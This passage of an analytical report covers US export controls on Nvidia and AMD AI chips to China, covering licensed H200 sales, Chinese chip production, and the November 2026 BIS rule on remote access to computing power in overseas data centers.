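| Quarter to April 27, 2025 | H20 chips | $4.6 billion | 10% |
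| Quarter to October 26, 2025 | H20 chips | about $50 million | 0.1% |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion | 2% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue had been falling for years. It was 26% in the year to January 2022, according to Nvidia's annual reports. Chinese customers more than doubled their spending over the next three years, but sales elsewhere grew much faster.

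After the H20 ban of April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments. It said it had also been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and couldn't easily sell it to anyone else.

Nvidia regained licenses that August, but its customers did not return. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said on the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The $50 million figure in the table comes from a summary of the same call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

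The H200 posed a different problem because Nvidia had mostly stopped making Hopper chips to focus on Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said he did not know whether Beijing would accept the chip even if Washington allowed it. By March 2026 he was saying that both governments had given the necessary approvals and that Nvidia was restarting production. A letter published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) contrasts that remark with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's April testimony that China had not allowed the sales and no H200s had been exported. Nvidia was therefore preparing to make more H200s for China while it was still unable to deliver those it already had.

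Nvidia was more careful in its financial forecasts. For the quarter to October 25, 2026, it predicted revenue of $108 billion, plus or minus 2%, assuming that China would buy no data center processors. It reported $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Without the $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper chips, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range.

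Halting those shipments therefore costs Nvidia little for now. The $2.4 billion was less than two days' revenue at that quarter's rate, and Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, excluding China (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). Nvidia could lose more on unsold stock. If it still owns most of the H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, it may have to write down their value, as it did with the H20. But customers outside China also buy H200s, so Nvidia should recover more of the cost this time.

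### The halt after Huang's return

On November 17, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She had been interim chief executive for less than a week. Huang had resigned after reports linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) said Nvidia's new management was clearly more cautious about the Chinese market.

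The board reinstated Huang on November 23, but Nvidia had not announced a restart of shipments by December 5. If the new managers' caution had caused the halt, shipments might have restarted after his return. But only twelve days had passed, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that something else caused the halt.

Huang may also have less say over the decision than before. On the day of the halt, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). When the board brought him back, it kept independent directors in charge of that oversight, and it is hiring a compliance chief who will report to a board committee, according to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026).

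The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for nearly four hours on December 3. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he conceded smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but insisted that Nvidia itself had followed the export rules. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he also expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers don't send chips to China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted the door to China "slammed shut." The hearing showed little support for H200 sales in either party, but it did not settle their future.

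Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expects their hearings and legislation to leave the White House less room to ease licensing, according to *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026). That matters to Nvidia even if its existing licenses remain valid, because it must reserve factory capacity many months before delivering new chips.

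### Selling below the threshold

Nvidia can also sell China chips too weak to need an American license. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards at about $11,400 each, according to the Reuters story *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Two of its sources said orders from China total more than six million cards, which would be worth about $68 billion.

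Nvidia will fill only a small part of that demand. One source told Reuters that customers might receive 5% to 10% of what they had requested, and another said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Chinese buyers expected to receive about 1% of their orders within four months. One large buyer projected total deliveries of 700,000 cards, worth about $8 billion, by the end of 2027.

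The orders probably exaggerate demand. A company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Sellers had a similar incentive when they applied for H200 licenses.

Even the smaller number is large enough to matter. A workstation card can score just under the TPP threshold of 4,800 without needing a license, because the separate test for performance density spares chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. The rules put no limit on how many of these cards Nvidia sells. If the RTX Pro 5500 comes close to that threshold, then:

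700,000 × 4,800 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 212,000

Together, 700,000 cards would have the same TPP as about 212,000 H200s, more than the roughly 200,000 that Beijing planned to admit in July. About 1.9 million cards would match all the Nvidia chips that Washington had licensed by May. A per-chip threshold only weakly limits a country's total computing power if buyers can get more chips.

But many small chips cannot fully replace fewer large ones in training, and the Chinese companies mainly want these cards for inference. Computing power also costs about 40% more on these cards, at least $2.38 per point of TPP at list prices, compared with about $1.71 on an H200. Buyers may be paying some of that premium to avoid a license, though the card's memory and Nvidia's pricing elsewhere also affect it.

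Nvidia blamed "outdated" export controls for the rush of orders (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). But factory capacity limits sales of the RTX PRO 5500 to China more than the controls do. TSMC makes the card, which uses the Blackwell architecture, and Radar Digital reports that Nvidia is prioritizing more advanced and profitable processors. Nvidia could probably deliver more cards to China by making fewer of the more profitable chips it sells elsewhere.

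Either government can also easily stop this business. Washington stopped earlier sales of the A800, H800 and H20, and in September 2025 Beijing told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another workstation card. There are no reports of a similar instruction about the RTX Pro 5500. If Beijing issued one, Nvidia would lose less than it did on the H20, because it developed this card for professional users in general and could sell the stock elsewhere.

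### AMD

AMD's first chip for China, the MI308, went through much the same cycle as Nvidia's H20. Washington restricted it in April 2025, AMD took a charge of about $800 million, and the administration cleared AMD and Nvidia to resume sales that July, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. AMD then reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, nearly 4% of its revenue and several times what Nvidia earned from all its licensed H20s. Beijing had publicly singled out Nvidia over security and antitrust, which may have helped AMD. But AMD expected only about $100 million from the chip in the following quarter.

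The January 2026 rule also made AMD's more powerful MI325X eligible for a license, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes. If AMD could charge the $27,000 that Nvidia charges for an H200, its 300,000 licensed chips would bring in about $8 billion, more than three-quarters of its total revenue in the last quarter of 2025. The licenses could therefore matter more to AMD than to Nvidia. But there are no reports that Beijing has approved the MI325X, and AMD may not have sold enough of them in the United States to use the full allowance.

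The argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software, doesn't fit AMD well. AMD's software, ROCm, is mostly open source and helps developers move CUDA programs to AMD chips. A Chinese company that adapts its programs to ROCm still depends on an American supplier, but it also gains some experience in moving programs off Nvidia chips.

### How much do Chinese chipmakers produce?

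The fullest count of the Chinese market covers 2025. The market research firm IDC estimated, in figures reported by Reuters in 2026, that vendors shipped about four million AI accelerator cards:

| Vendor | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 2,200,000 | 55% |
| Huawei | about 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba's chip unit) | about 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | about 160,000 | 4% |
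| Cambricon | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip unit) | about 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese vendors | about 340,000 | 9% |

Chinese vendors had about 41% of the market together, up from roughly 30% in 2024 on IDC's count.

Other estimates are very different. According to BNN Bloomberg, Huang has said that Nvidia once had almost all of China's market for AI data center chips and that American restrictions left it with practically none. Bernstein analysts forecast that Nvidia's share would fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. According to the headline of James's August 2026 article, "homemade chips" were cornering the market.

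These figures measure different things. Huang was talking about what Nvidia could still sell to data centers after the bans, while IDC counted a whole year that began before the H20 ban. IDC also counted cards, so a cheap inference card has as much weight as a powerful training chip, whereas an estimate based on revenue gives expensive chips more weight. Most of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards can't have been H20s sold that year. Even at a low price of $12,000 each, the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold in the quarter before the ban would amount to fewer than 400,000 chips. Older stock, workstation cards and gray-market imports probably make up much of the rest.

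Estimates of Huawei's AI chip supply in 2025 vary by a factor of four. BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while IDC estimated that it shipped 812,000. Kessler was estimating production capacity, whereas shipments can include chips made earlier. Huawei had also obtained a large stock of processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip, that TSMC had made for an intermediary. Counts also depend on whether they refer to dies or packaged chips, because Huawei's 910C combines two dies in one package. Its reported plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 would therefore take 1.2 million working dies.

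Manufacturing limits all the Chinese vendors. They rely mainly on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest patterns. SMIC has to print those patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that only about one in five of Cambricon's most advanced dies worked. Cambricon still planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than four times IDC's figure for 2025. It clearly had enough customers, as its revenue had grown about 25-fold in the first nine months of 2025, to 4.6 billion yuan.

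High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei's production even more. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about two million stacks in 2026. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei's target of 600,000 chips would require 4.8 million stacks. The company would have to get the rest from stockpiles, smuggled parts or the high-bandwidth memory of its own that it announced in 2025. Reliable figures for Huawei's 2026 memory output are not public.

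Alibaba both makes and buys AI chips. In early 2026, while American officials were still delaying H200 licenses, it released the Zhenwu 810E, a chip for training and inference, according to Wang and Delach. Yet it has also joined the rush to buy RTX cards, and Washington has licensed 75,000 Nvidia chips for it. Its interest in Nvidia chips suggests that its own chip unit cannot make all the chips it needs.

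### Do sales preserve dependence or strengthen a rival?

Supporters of licensed sales predict that Chinese developers will keep building on Nvidia's software if they can buy its chips, and that the revenue will pay for American research. Huang warns that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Opponents predict that Beijing will take the chips it needs, protect its chipmakers anyway and end up with more computing power. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's warning that the H200 would "turbocharge China's military."

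Both chief executives have a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

Nvidia's results in 2026 weakened the claim about research funding. In November 2025, Kress said that Nvidia needed access to China to remain competitive, according to Fortune (2025). Over the following year, the company's quarterly revenue doubled with almost no revenue from China. At Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75%, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales would have produced about $1.8 billion in gross profit before the tariff. The company had an adjusted operating profit of about $64 billion in the previous quarter, after paying for its research, so it is hard to identify a project that depended on Chinese revenue. If TSMC's capacity is full, a newly made chip for China may also replace one that Nvidia could have sold elsewhere, which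 would make the net gain even smaller.

Supporters had stronger evidence for their claims about demand. AsiaOne reported that Chinese chips still can't match some of the H200's capabilities, especially when it is combined with Nvidia's software. Chinese companies have also tried to buy millions of RTX cards for inference, which Beijing wanted them to run on domestic chips. But a chip shortage could explain those orders just as well as loyalty to Nvidia's CUDA software, since Huawei and its rivals can't supply enough chips.

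Huang's warning about a protected market is partly right, but Washington could not have prevented that market by issuing licenses alone. China resisted both the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed their sale. It has also provided its chipmakers with as much as $70 billion in subsidies, according to Wang and Delach. This supports the opponents' prediction that Beijing would protect its industry whatever Washington did. Supporters can reply that the H20 ban had already taught Beijing not to rely on American supply, and that steadier access might have led to a different policy. That is possible, but Beijing was promoting domestic chips long before 2025.

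The same import limits kept the opponents' main fear from coming true through legal sales. Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,000. By that measure, the roughly 89,000 H200s that Nvidia's licensed sales would cover equal about 117,000 910Cs, or a fifth of Huawei's production target for 2026. All 579,868 licensed Nvidia chips would have equaled about 765,000 910Cs, more than the whole target. Opponents were therefore right that the licenses could have added a great deal of computing power, but Beijing decided not to use most of them.

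Their case would have been strongest if Beijing had carried out its July plan in full and admitted up to 200,000 H200s for training only. Chinese developers would have gained the equivalent of about 264,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, and Huawei would have lost few or no sales because it reportedly couldn't meet demand anyway. Training on Nvidia chips would have kept some developers using Nvidia's CUDA software, but they would also have had to learn Huawei's competing software, CANN, to run the finished models on Huawei hardware.

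Demand in 2027 should make it easier to tell whether Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips because they depend on its software or because domestic chips are scarce. If they still wait for Nvidia's chips when Huawei and Cambricon have chips to spare, software is probably the reason. If they stop ordering RTX cards once domestic chips are available, the dependence that Huang wants to preserve came mostly from a lack of alternatives.

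## What do the licenses mean for cloud providers and rented computing?

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in another country. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a license when a data center abroad supplies Chinese companies with more computing power than 757 H200s provide. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will receive or use them.

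### Why renting was legal

An engineer in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia without the chips leaving the country. The engineer uploads code and data over a network and downloads the results, which can include the weights of a newly trained model. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity this way. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

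Since November 2023, BIS has required a license for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a license to buy an H100, but not to rent one from a Singaporean company.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also moved the ownership restriction to a different part of the regulations. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, sellers were unsure whether the ownership restriction still applied. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the restriction predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force.

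The same guidance let data centers that already held chips without the required license keep using them "until further notice," in the words of the law firm Hogan Lovells. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, discussed this under the heading "Safe Harbor?", and the doubt seems justified because BIS can withdraw the promise at any time.

### How much did Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has published a reliable total. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), BIS gave no estimate when it issued the new rule. The best figures come from press reports about individual deals.

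The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks holding about 2,300 Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million, and that its customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai AI company. The next month, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had secured most of the 15,000 Blackwell chips that the Japanese company Datasection was running in Osaka. In March 2026, the Journal reported a plan for ByteDance to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud.

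TPP allows a rough comparison with the H200. A Blackwell B200 scores about 36,000, and the version in Nvidia's large racks about 40,000.

| Chinese customer | Operator and place | Blackwell chips | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | about 2,300 | about 5,800 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | most of 15,000 | up to 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | about 36,000 (planned) | about 82,000 |

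If ByteDance's plan went ahead in full, these three deals would supply computing power equal to that of up to 122,000 H200s. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026 would cover about 89,000 H200s. Tencent is known to have received about 10,000 H200s on the mainland, so its Japanese deal alone may have given it three times as much computing power. Renting probably mattered more to the largest Chinese companies than the H200 licenses that drew so much political argument.

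Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, may have been a bigger supplier than any of these operators. Large Chinese technology companies rented capacity in its Southeast Asian data centers, which held billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Reports disagree on the amount. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. A headline displayed with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China enabled by a former Megaspeed executive's ties to Jensen Huang.

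At the price of about $43,000 a chip that Indosat paid, even $7 billion would buy around 160,000 Blackwell chips. But neither figure measures rented computing, because some of the hardware may have gone to China, and some of the capacity may have gone to other customers or gone unused.

Chinese companies have also rented chips inside the United States. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips there from Oracle, an American cloud company.

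### What now needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

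The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the license requirement depend on how a data center will use the chips, rather than declaring rented computing an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a license if they know that the chips will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume of computing power." *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) applies this requirement to data centers "wherever located" and to both direct and indirect access. The requirement also covers access by companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes.

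In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a seller's deliberate failure to ask. If a new Malaysian company with no other customers orders 10,000 chips for a building that ByteDance has reserved, Nvidia can't avoid the license requirement by leaving the tenant's name out of the contract.

The rule also applies after the first sale, because American export regulations treat a change in an item's use as a transfer. If an operator in Thailand buys chips to serve Thai banks and two years later wants to rent them to Alibaba, it must first get a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that this holds even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. American law often exempts foreign-made products that contain only a little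 controlled American content, but BIS allows no such exemption here, so a Japanese server with covered American chips is subject to the rule no matter how much of its value is Japanese.

The licensing rules may not cover chips rented out within the United States. A chip that goes to a data center in Virginia and stays there is never exported, sent between foreign countries or transferred within one. If those terms have their ordinary meaning, Oracle could still rent the chip to ByteDance without a license, although the phrase "wherever located" suggests otherwise.

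BIS will review applications case by case, which is more generous than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies face when they want to own chips abroad. A Malaysian operator that applies to buy chips and rent them to Tencent gets an open-minded review, at least on paper, while Tencent would probably be refused the same chips for its own Malaysian data center.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

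BIS set the threshold for "significant" computing power at more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the combined TPP of all the chips that count. For the H200, the arithmetic is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

An operator can supply up to 757 H200s without exceeding the threshold, because a 758th would bring the total to 12,000,656. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so the practical limit is 94 servers.

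Nvidia now sells much of its best hardware as racks of 72 closely connected chips, and a customer reaches the limit with very few of them. The figures below are for dense data at the number format that gives the highest score:

| System | TPP per chip | Chips | TPP per system | Systems allowed without a license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server | 15,832 | 8 | 126,656 | 94 |
| GB200 rack (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 72 | 2,880,000 | 4 |
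| GB300 rack (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 72 | 4,320,000 | 2 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 140,000 | 72 | 10,080,000 | 1 |

The last row of the table uses Nvidia's 4-bit training speed for the Rubin chip, 35,000 trillion operations per second. Nvidia also gives a higher 4-bit speed for inference, 50,000 trillion. At that speed, one rack would score 14,400,000 and need a license by itself.

The rule clearly applies to the large deals that reporters have uncovered. INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia total about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold, and ByteDance's Malaysian plan would be more than a hundred times the threshold.

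It leaves room for a fair amount of smaller work. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200. On 757 chips that would take five months:

2,788,000 hours ÷ 757 chips ≈ 3,680 hours ≈ 153 days

A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough computing power without a license to repeat a training run that startled American investors in early 2025. Leading developers now use far more than that, so the threshold should constrain them most.

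The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders looks more generous than the new threshold, but it would have applied to chips that a buyer would own. A buyer could have received up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H200s, and a buyer's total could have grown with each year's purchases. The new threshold limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use at one time, no matter how long they rent.

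### Linked data centers and small customers

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. Data centers are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as if they were one facility. Suppose a cloud company has three linked buildings near Singapore, each with 300 H200s rented to Chinese companies. Each building is well below the threshold, but together the 900 chips score 14.2 million.

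Large cloud companies build their networks to work this way, so the provision affects them more than it affects a local company with one site. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier to prove but reduce the flexibility that makes a large cloud efficient.

It is less clear what happens when a Chinese company rents from many unrelated operators. Ten contracts for 700 H200s each would give it 7,000 chips, and each operator would be under the limit. Slow connections between distant sites would make these chips a poor substitute for one cluster in training, but they would work well for inference.

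Operators with many small Chinese customers also need to know whether those customers' usage is counted together or separately. If ten Chinese startups each rent 100 H200s from the same data center, they use about 1.6 million TPP each and 15.8 million combined. Morrison Foerster's analysis describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies," which suggests adding the ten together, while Wiley describes it as applying to "an entity," which suggests counting each one separately. The difference could determine whether a commercial cloud with no large Chinese tenant needs a license. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies raise the counting method in their comments to BIS.

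### Existing customers and the recommender exception

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, and applying by then isn't enough. Nvidia said that reviewing and licensing its H200 sales took more than half a year, so an operator that applied on the first day could easily miss the deadline.

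The penalty for continuing without a license is that the operator may "face future export restrictions." This wording probably reflects a legal difficulty, since BIS may have no new export or transfer to license if the chips arrived years ago and the same customer is still using them. BIS can still threaten to cut off the operator's next chips. If Datasection in Osaka still serves Tencent, that threat would force it to choose between a large tenant and its supply of new Nvidia hardware. The threat would matter much less to an operator that doesn't plan to expand.

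BIS also gave some shipments already on their way when the rule took effect a conditional 30 days to complete their journey.

The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online store displays or the video a social media app plays next. BIS reasoned that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exception is valuable to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos, and to Alibaba and other retailers with shoppers outside China.

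It may also be the hardest part of the rule to enforce. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an operator usually can't see what a customer is computing. The operator could require customers to promise in the contract not to train language models, or watch for signs of such training, such as thousands of chips exchanging data at once for weeks. But large recommenders also need training, and their designs increasingly resemble those of language models, so even a careful operator might struggle to tell the two apart.

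### Five countries where most buyers now need a license

The second part of the rule applies whether or not a data center has Chinese customers. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

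Exporters do not need a license for chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided they report the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping a data center in Malaysia without waiting for BIS approval, while a Malaysian competitor needs a license for the same chips.

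The exclusion covers only the requirement for these five countries. If Microsoft wanted to rent 2,000 H200s in Malaysia to ByteDance, it would face the same license requirement as anyone else. American ownership makes it easier to get the chips to Malaysia, but it doesn't let the operator supply more of their computing power to China.

The rule also affects chip designers. A foundry such as TSMC must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless it can show otherwise, and BIS has now removed some of the ways to show this for designers in countries that face a license requirement. A Singaporean startup may therefore find it harder to get a chip made, even if the chip has nothing to do with China.

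### Who loses business, and who might gain it

Southeast Asian operators with Chinese tenants have the most to lose. For example, a Malaysian company with 5,000 H200s, all rented to Chinese customers, could apply for a license, or cut those customers back to 757 chips and look for new tenants for the rest. Nvidia's sales suggest that demand for computing power elsewhere is strong, so the chips shouldn't sit idle for long. The operator may still have to accept a lower price or a shorter contract, and it needs a license to buy replacement chips. A local operator with no Chinese customers has fewer problems, but it too must now wait for BIS, unlike its American rivals.

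All operators also have to conduct what BIS calls "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A customer registered in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. Because indirect access also counts, operators can't rely on a reseller's assurances about its customers. The Financial Times reported that Tencent obtained computing capacity in Japan through a third party, the kind of arrangement an operator would now have to investigate. The ownership test also gives Chinese AI startups another reason to move their headquarters abroad, since a company that has truly moved and has no Chinese parent would fall outside it.

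The rules are a particular problem for Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud serve foreign customers from data centers in several of the five countries. They already needed a license to own advanced chips there, so the obvious way to offer advanced computing was to lease capacity from another company. Now the rules probably cover leased capacity too, because the computing power goes to a company headquartered in China, even if the final user is a Thai retailer. The Chinese companies can still offer foreign customers older chips, Chinese chips or small amounts of leased capacity, but an American competitor can offer much more.

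American cloud companies could win some of those foreign customers, and their exemption lets them expand faster than local rivals in the five countries. They could also lose Chinese customers, which they don't usually report separately. The gain looks larger than the loss for a company such as Microsoft, but the two may be closer for Oracle because of its business with ByteDance.

### Was the earlier renting legal?

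The new rule includes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable assertions." Wiley holds that American export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions support this view.

BIS could argue that the 2023 ownership restriction covers some rentals, because it applied to chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If an operator bought a cluster to one Chinese tenant's specifications and rented all of it to that tenant for the cluster's entire useful life, officials could say the chips were for the tenant from the beginning. BIS also warned in May 2025 that supplying chips might require a license if the supplier knew that a Chinese customer would use them to train models for weapons or military intelligence.

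For ordinary commercial renting, Wiley's position is stronger. BIS called the requirement "new" in its own rule, and it is hard to punish someone for not getting a license that the agency had twice indicated was unnecessary. In January 2026 the House also passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law fell short. The question still matters to operators because the government generally has five years to seek penalties for an export violation. An operator that applies for a license to keep a Chinese tenant must also describe that relationship to the agency that could investigate it.

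Morrison Foerster and Wiley published advice on the day the rule took effect. Wiley called the rule long awaited and said it narrowed BIS's old position on cloud computing without overturning it. Morrison Foerster thought companies had expected some of the changes but not others, and urged clients to consider raising objections with BIS, either directly or through trade associations.

### Caught between Beijing and Washington

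Beijing has reportedly told companies to keep most of their American-licensed H200s outside the mainland. A company that wanted to obey would naturally think of Malaysia or Singapore, where Chinese companies already rent so much. But Washington's easing of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, as Baker McKenzie note, and the United States counts Hong Kong as part of China. These are the choices for a company such as ByteDance:

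| Where the H200s would be | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own site on the mainland | Case-by-case review | Import approval, seldom given |
| Its own site in Hong Kong | Case-by-case review | No mainland import approval needed |
| Its own site in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | No mainland import approval needed |
| Rented in Malaysia, up to 757 | No license for the renting itself | No mainland import approval needed |
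| Rented in Malaysia, 758 or more | Case-by-case review since November 19 | No mainland import approval needed |

Apart from Macau, which is tiny, Hong Kong is the only place where ByteDance could own a large number of H200s without bringing them through mainland customs or facing a presumption of denial. The United States treats Hong Kong as China, which usually makes business harder for companies there but helps them in this case.

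Beijing's instruction could explain why about 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong in early November, but chips waiting for Chinese approval would have piled up there anyway. Nvidia also recorded too few sales for Chinese companies to have bought most of those chips to run in Hong Kong.

The conflict between the two governments helps explain why the chips stayed. Beijing was keeping most of them out of the mainland, and BIS would probably have refused to let the same buyers take them to Malaysia. The new rule did not contribute, since it took effect after Reuters reported the stockpile. One day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, but it gave no reason.

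The American ownership restriction better explains why Chinese companies used Blackwell chips abroad. They did so in Indonesia, Japan and Malaysia, and in the three deals above someone else operated the data center. A company that can rent chips abroad but can't easily own them would be expected to rent. Beijing's instruction isn't needed to explain the pattern, because the Indonesian and Japanese deals became public in 2025, before Washington had licensed any H200s.

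Those rented Blackwells also made an H200 in Hong Kong less attractive. A company that could use a newer chip in Osaka had little reason to search for scarce electricity in Hong Kong to run an older one. If BIS refuses most of the new licenses, Chinese companies will be able to rent fewer of these chips after February 17 and will have more reason to press Beijing to let H200s into the mainland. Beijing could agree, or it could treat the loss of rented chips as further proof that American supply is unreliable and direct the companies to Huawei.

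BIS has licensed ByteDance to buy 75,000 H200s from Nvidia for use in China, about 99 times as many as the company can rent in Malaysia without a license. This is odd in one respect, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a tenant within minutes if the U.S. government objects to what the tenant is doing, while the government cannot switch off an H200 that ByteDance owns in Shenzhen. There are still reasons to worry more about renting. It gave Chinese companies access to Blackwell chips, and the H200 licenses require sellers and buyers to disclose much more about who will use the hardware.

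## Which workloads get the licensed chips?

Beijing wants Chinese companies to use licensed H200s for training AI models and to run the finished models on Chinese chips. While H200s are scarce, most companies would probably divide the work that way without being told. No public record shows how companies are using the chips delivered since August.

### The July conditions

Under the plan that The Information reported on July 8, 2026, companies could use H200s only for training and only with public data, not sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers. They were to run inference on Chinese chips.

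Accounts differ on how strictly Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Trivium China said without qualification that Chinese processors would do the inference, while the Reuters story on AsiaOne said Beijing wanted companies to "prioritise" them. The Reuters account fits later events better, because in October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were ordering millions of Nvidia's RTX cards, mainly for inference.

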